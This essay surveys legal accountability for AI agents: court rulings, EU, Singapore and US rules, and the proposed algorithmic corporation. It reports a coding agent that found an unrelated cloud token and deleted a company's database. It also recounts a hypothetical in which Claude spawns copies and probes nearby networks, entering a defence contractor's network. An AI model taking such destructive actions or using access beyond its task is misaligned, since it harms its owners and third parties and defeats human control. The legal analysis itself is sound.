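In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a US court allowed a claim to proceed that Workday, which sells AI software for screening job applicants, had acted as an employer's agent. The alleged agent was the company, not its software. A vendor can therefore face a claim of its own even when its customer made the final decision.

In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, lifted an order that had stopped Perplexity's Comet shopping agent from buying things on Amazon for its users. The court said Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of hacking law, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. In the court's view, the user accesses the site through the agent, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's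 AI shopping agent*. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the ruling was still in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling could increase the risk for users. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) suggests that a user might violate hacking law through an agent even if the agent itself cannot violate it. If Maya's agent entered a part of a supplier's site that was closed to her, a court might treat Maya as the one who accessed it.

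None of these three decisions settles whether a user must pay when an agent exceeds its instructions. An incident in April 2026 shows what such a case might involve. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, tried to fix a credential problem on its own. It found a token for the company's cloud storage in a file unrelated to its task and used the token to delete the volume holding the main database. Nobody had asked it to do this, although the token made it technically possible. Brinsa also reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat agents as independent actors, so companies should not expect the commission to accept "the agent did it" as a defence.

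A pending case may clarify what developers owe the public. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks, including the Hugging Face intrusion. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. California did not need to trace the intrusion to a named employee before suing OpenAI.

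### Which practices are compulsory

Singapore's framework is still guidance. Sylvia Lim, an MP, asked what would trigger a move from a voluntary code to enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026), the ministry responsible for digital policy, replied in writing on 6 May that agents' uses and the appropriate safeguards were still evolving. It said it would monitor deployments with sector regulators and adjust the framework as necessary, but did not name a trigger. Lim also asked how the ministry would ensure "meaningful human accountability" without disclosure requirements. In response, the ministry cited the framework's advice on human approval and on telling users that they are dealing with an agent.

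A voluntary framework can still have legal effects. If a customer's contract requires a company to follow it, a company that ignores it may be in breach. A court in a negligence case could also use the framework as evidence of what careful companies do, although a company might show that it managed the risk another way.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of certain high-risk systems to register themselves and their systems in an EU database before putting the systems on the market. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that this probably leaves out most agents, and that the database does not control what a registered system does when it runs. An agent that screens job applicants might qualify as high-risk, but one that orders office furniture probably would not. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the duties for high-risk systems have moved to December 2027 and August 2028.

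Since 2 August 2026, another EU duty has required that people be able to tell when they are dealing with an AI system. Vonk puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of global turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for smaller companies. If Maya's agent writes to a salesperson in the EU, this duty would require disclosure that the writer is an AI, but not that it is `purchasing-17` or who supervises it.

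The AI Act divides its duties mainly between the provider, who develops a system, and the deployer, who uses it. Osmond and Jego (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that this division breaks down when a deployer takes someone else's model, adds a program that lets it act repeatedly, and connects it to a live database. The Act partly addresses this by treating a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider, but that rule does not cover agents outside the high-risk category.

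In the United States, California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to address the risk that a model evades human control. Arbel and colleagues note that the law does not specify how to attribute such evasion when a system has millions of running copies. California also forbids bots, in some cases, from deceiving people about being machines, but that rule does not require a bot to disclose which machine it is. US standards work on agent identity has not created a duty to give agents identifiers.

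China's internet regulator has called for a central registration platform for agents, as the Singapore Consensus noted, but this does not in itself oblige companies to register. Australia's defence department requires an identifiable "Accountable Officer" for each function that uses AI, and officials must document every transfer of that accountability. This is an internal policy for one department, not a law for businesses.

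None of these rules would require Maya's company to give its purchasing agent an identifier or name a supervisor for it. A bank or hospital should also check its sector's rules, which may be stricter. Osmond and Jego surveyed 11 laws and frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI as of March 2026. A legislature that wanted to require registration would therefore have to decide what counts as an agent.

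### Why it is hard to count AI agents

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story set in 2030. A user lets Claude speed up a slow home internet connection. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model and sends out small, cheap Qwen models to examine nearby networks. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the user's connection has been using a defence contractor's network. The log lists a version of Claude that nobody recognises, and the Qwen models no longer exist.

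The Claudes could count as one agent because they started as identical copies, or as 18 because each had its own task and memory. Models from different companies may work together so closely that they act as one. An agent's model, instructions and memory may be replaced one at a time until nothing of the original remains. Even if everyone agreed to count agents by their goals, outsiders would have to infer those goals from behaviour, and two copies can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

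The number of copies matters less for some purposes than others. The desk suppliers do not care whether one copy placed all 12 orders or four copies placed three each. They need a link between an AI's actions and a human or organisation, which Arbel and colleagues call thin identity. Thick identity is harder to establish because it requires separating AI agents into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty reaches the unit that caused the harm.

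Arbel and colleagues explain the need for thick identity with twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, punishment will never deter Betty. Punishing only one twin will also fail to deter them if each is happy as long as one of them succeeds. Arbel and colleagues think AI agents must eventually face penalties as well as their owners, because owners can take every reasonable precaution and still fail to predict or prevent harm. They compare this to an employee who kills someone and faces punishment whether or not the employer is also liable.

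### The algorithmic corporation

Their solution is the "A-corp", short for algorithmic corporation. It would be a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. If Maya's company used one for purchasing, it might work like this:

1. The company registers the A-corp and discloses who owns it. A public registry lists the A-corp's public keys.
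2. An AI manager receives the private key, which lets it spend the A-corp's money and sign contracts.
3. The manager gives other AI systems limited tokens. One might allow price comparisons but no purchases.
4. A supplier checks the signature on each order against the registry and rejects an order outside the listed permissions.
5. If there is a dispute, the supplier can sue the A-corp. Investigators can follow the tokens back to the main key and then to the owner.

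This avoids having to count the AI systems involved. Every action signed with a valid key or token belongs to the A-corp, which cannot argue that a sub-agent exceeded its authority. Under this strict rule, suppliers would not have to argue about apparent authority, but the rule would not have prevented the desk purchases, because each of the 12 orders of $4,000 would have fallen under a published limit of $5,000 per order.

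The A-corp would own the money and computing power its AI systems need. Arbel and colleagues argue that an AI manager would therefore have reason to share control only with systems whose goals matched its own. An A-corp whose manager chose badly would waste its resources and eventually fail. Over time, the surviving A-corps should each behave like a single agent with coherent goals, even if nobody knows how many models they contain.

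This prediction concerns institutions that do not yet exist, and it depends on AI systems changing their behaviour when they stand to lose resources. Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives, but a model that responds to a stated penalty there may not connect a purchase today with a lawsuit next year. A price-comparison agent that exists for one minute has even less to lose, so its manager would have to anticipate the lawsuit and restrict the agent.

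### Empty shells, stolen keys and unsigned acts

The proposal would normally give owners limited liability, so they could lose what they had invested in the A-corp but not their other assets. Suppose Maya's company put $10,000 into its purchasing A-corp, which then ordered $48,000 worth of desks. The suppliers could recover about 21 cents on the dollar, unless they reclaimed the desks or found a way to hold Maya's company liable. Without an A-corp, Maya's company would probably owe the full amount, so a structure intended to improve accountability could leave the suppliers worse off.

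Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already "pierce the corporate veil" and make owners pay personally when a company has too little capital or its owners mix its money with their own. They want courts to use this power aggressively for A-corps, and they would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was necessary. Suppliers could also refuse to deal with a poorly funded A-corp, but a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle has no such choice, which is one reason Arbel and colleagues want registration to be compulsory.

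Veil piercing requires a lawsuit, which may cost more than a $4,000 order is worth. A surety bond, which is a third party's guarantee to pay claims, would be simpler. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes Kevin Werbach's proposal for several levels of agent registration, the highest of which includes such a bond. A $50,000 bond would have covered all 12 orders without anyone having to sue the owner.

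The rule that every signed action belongs to the A-corp has a weakness when keys are stolen. If a thief used the main key to order $48,000 worth of laptops, the A-corp would have to pay, although neither its owner nor its AI manager wanted them. Arbel and colleagues point out that an administrator can revoke a stolen token, but revocation does not undo earlier purchases. The strict rule gives the A-corp a good reason to protect its keys and lets suppliers trust a signature. A fairer version might limit the A-corp's losses once it reports the theft, as many countries do for bank cards. It would need to require evidence of the theft, or an A-corp could get out of a bad deal by claiming its key was stolen.

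An agent that does not sign its actions creates the opposite problem, because under the proposal an action is legally attributed to an A-corp only if it carries the A-corp's certificate. Arbel and colleagues would require AI agents to present credentials in economically significant dealings and would penalise businesses that failed to check them. Those penalties might discourage a supplier from trading with an anonymous agent, but the victim of a break-in, such as Hugging Face, has not agreed to deal with the agent at all. The victim's claim would still fall under ordinary law and would therefore depend on what the people who ran the agent knew and what they did to stop it.
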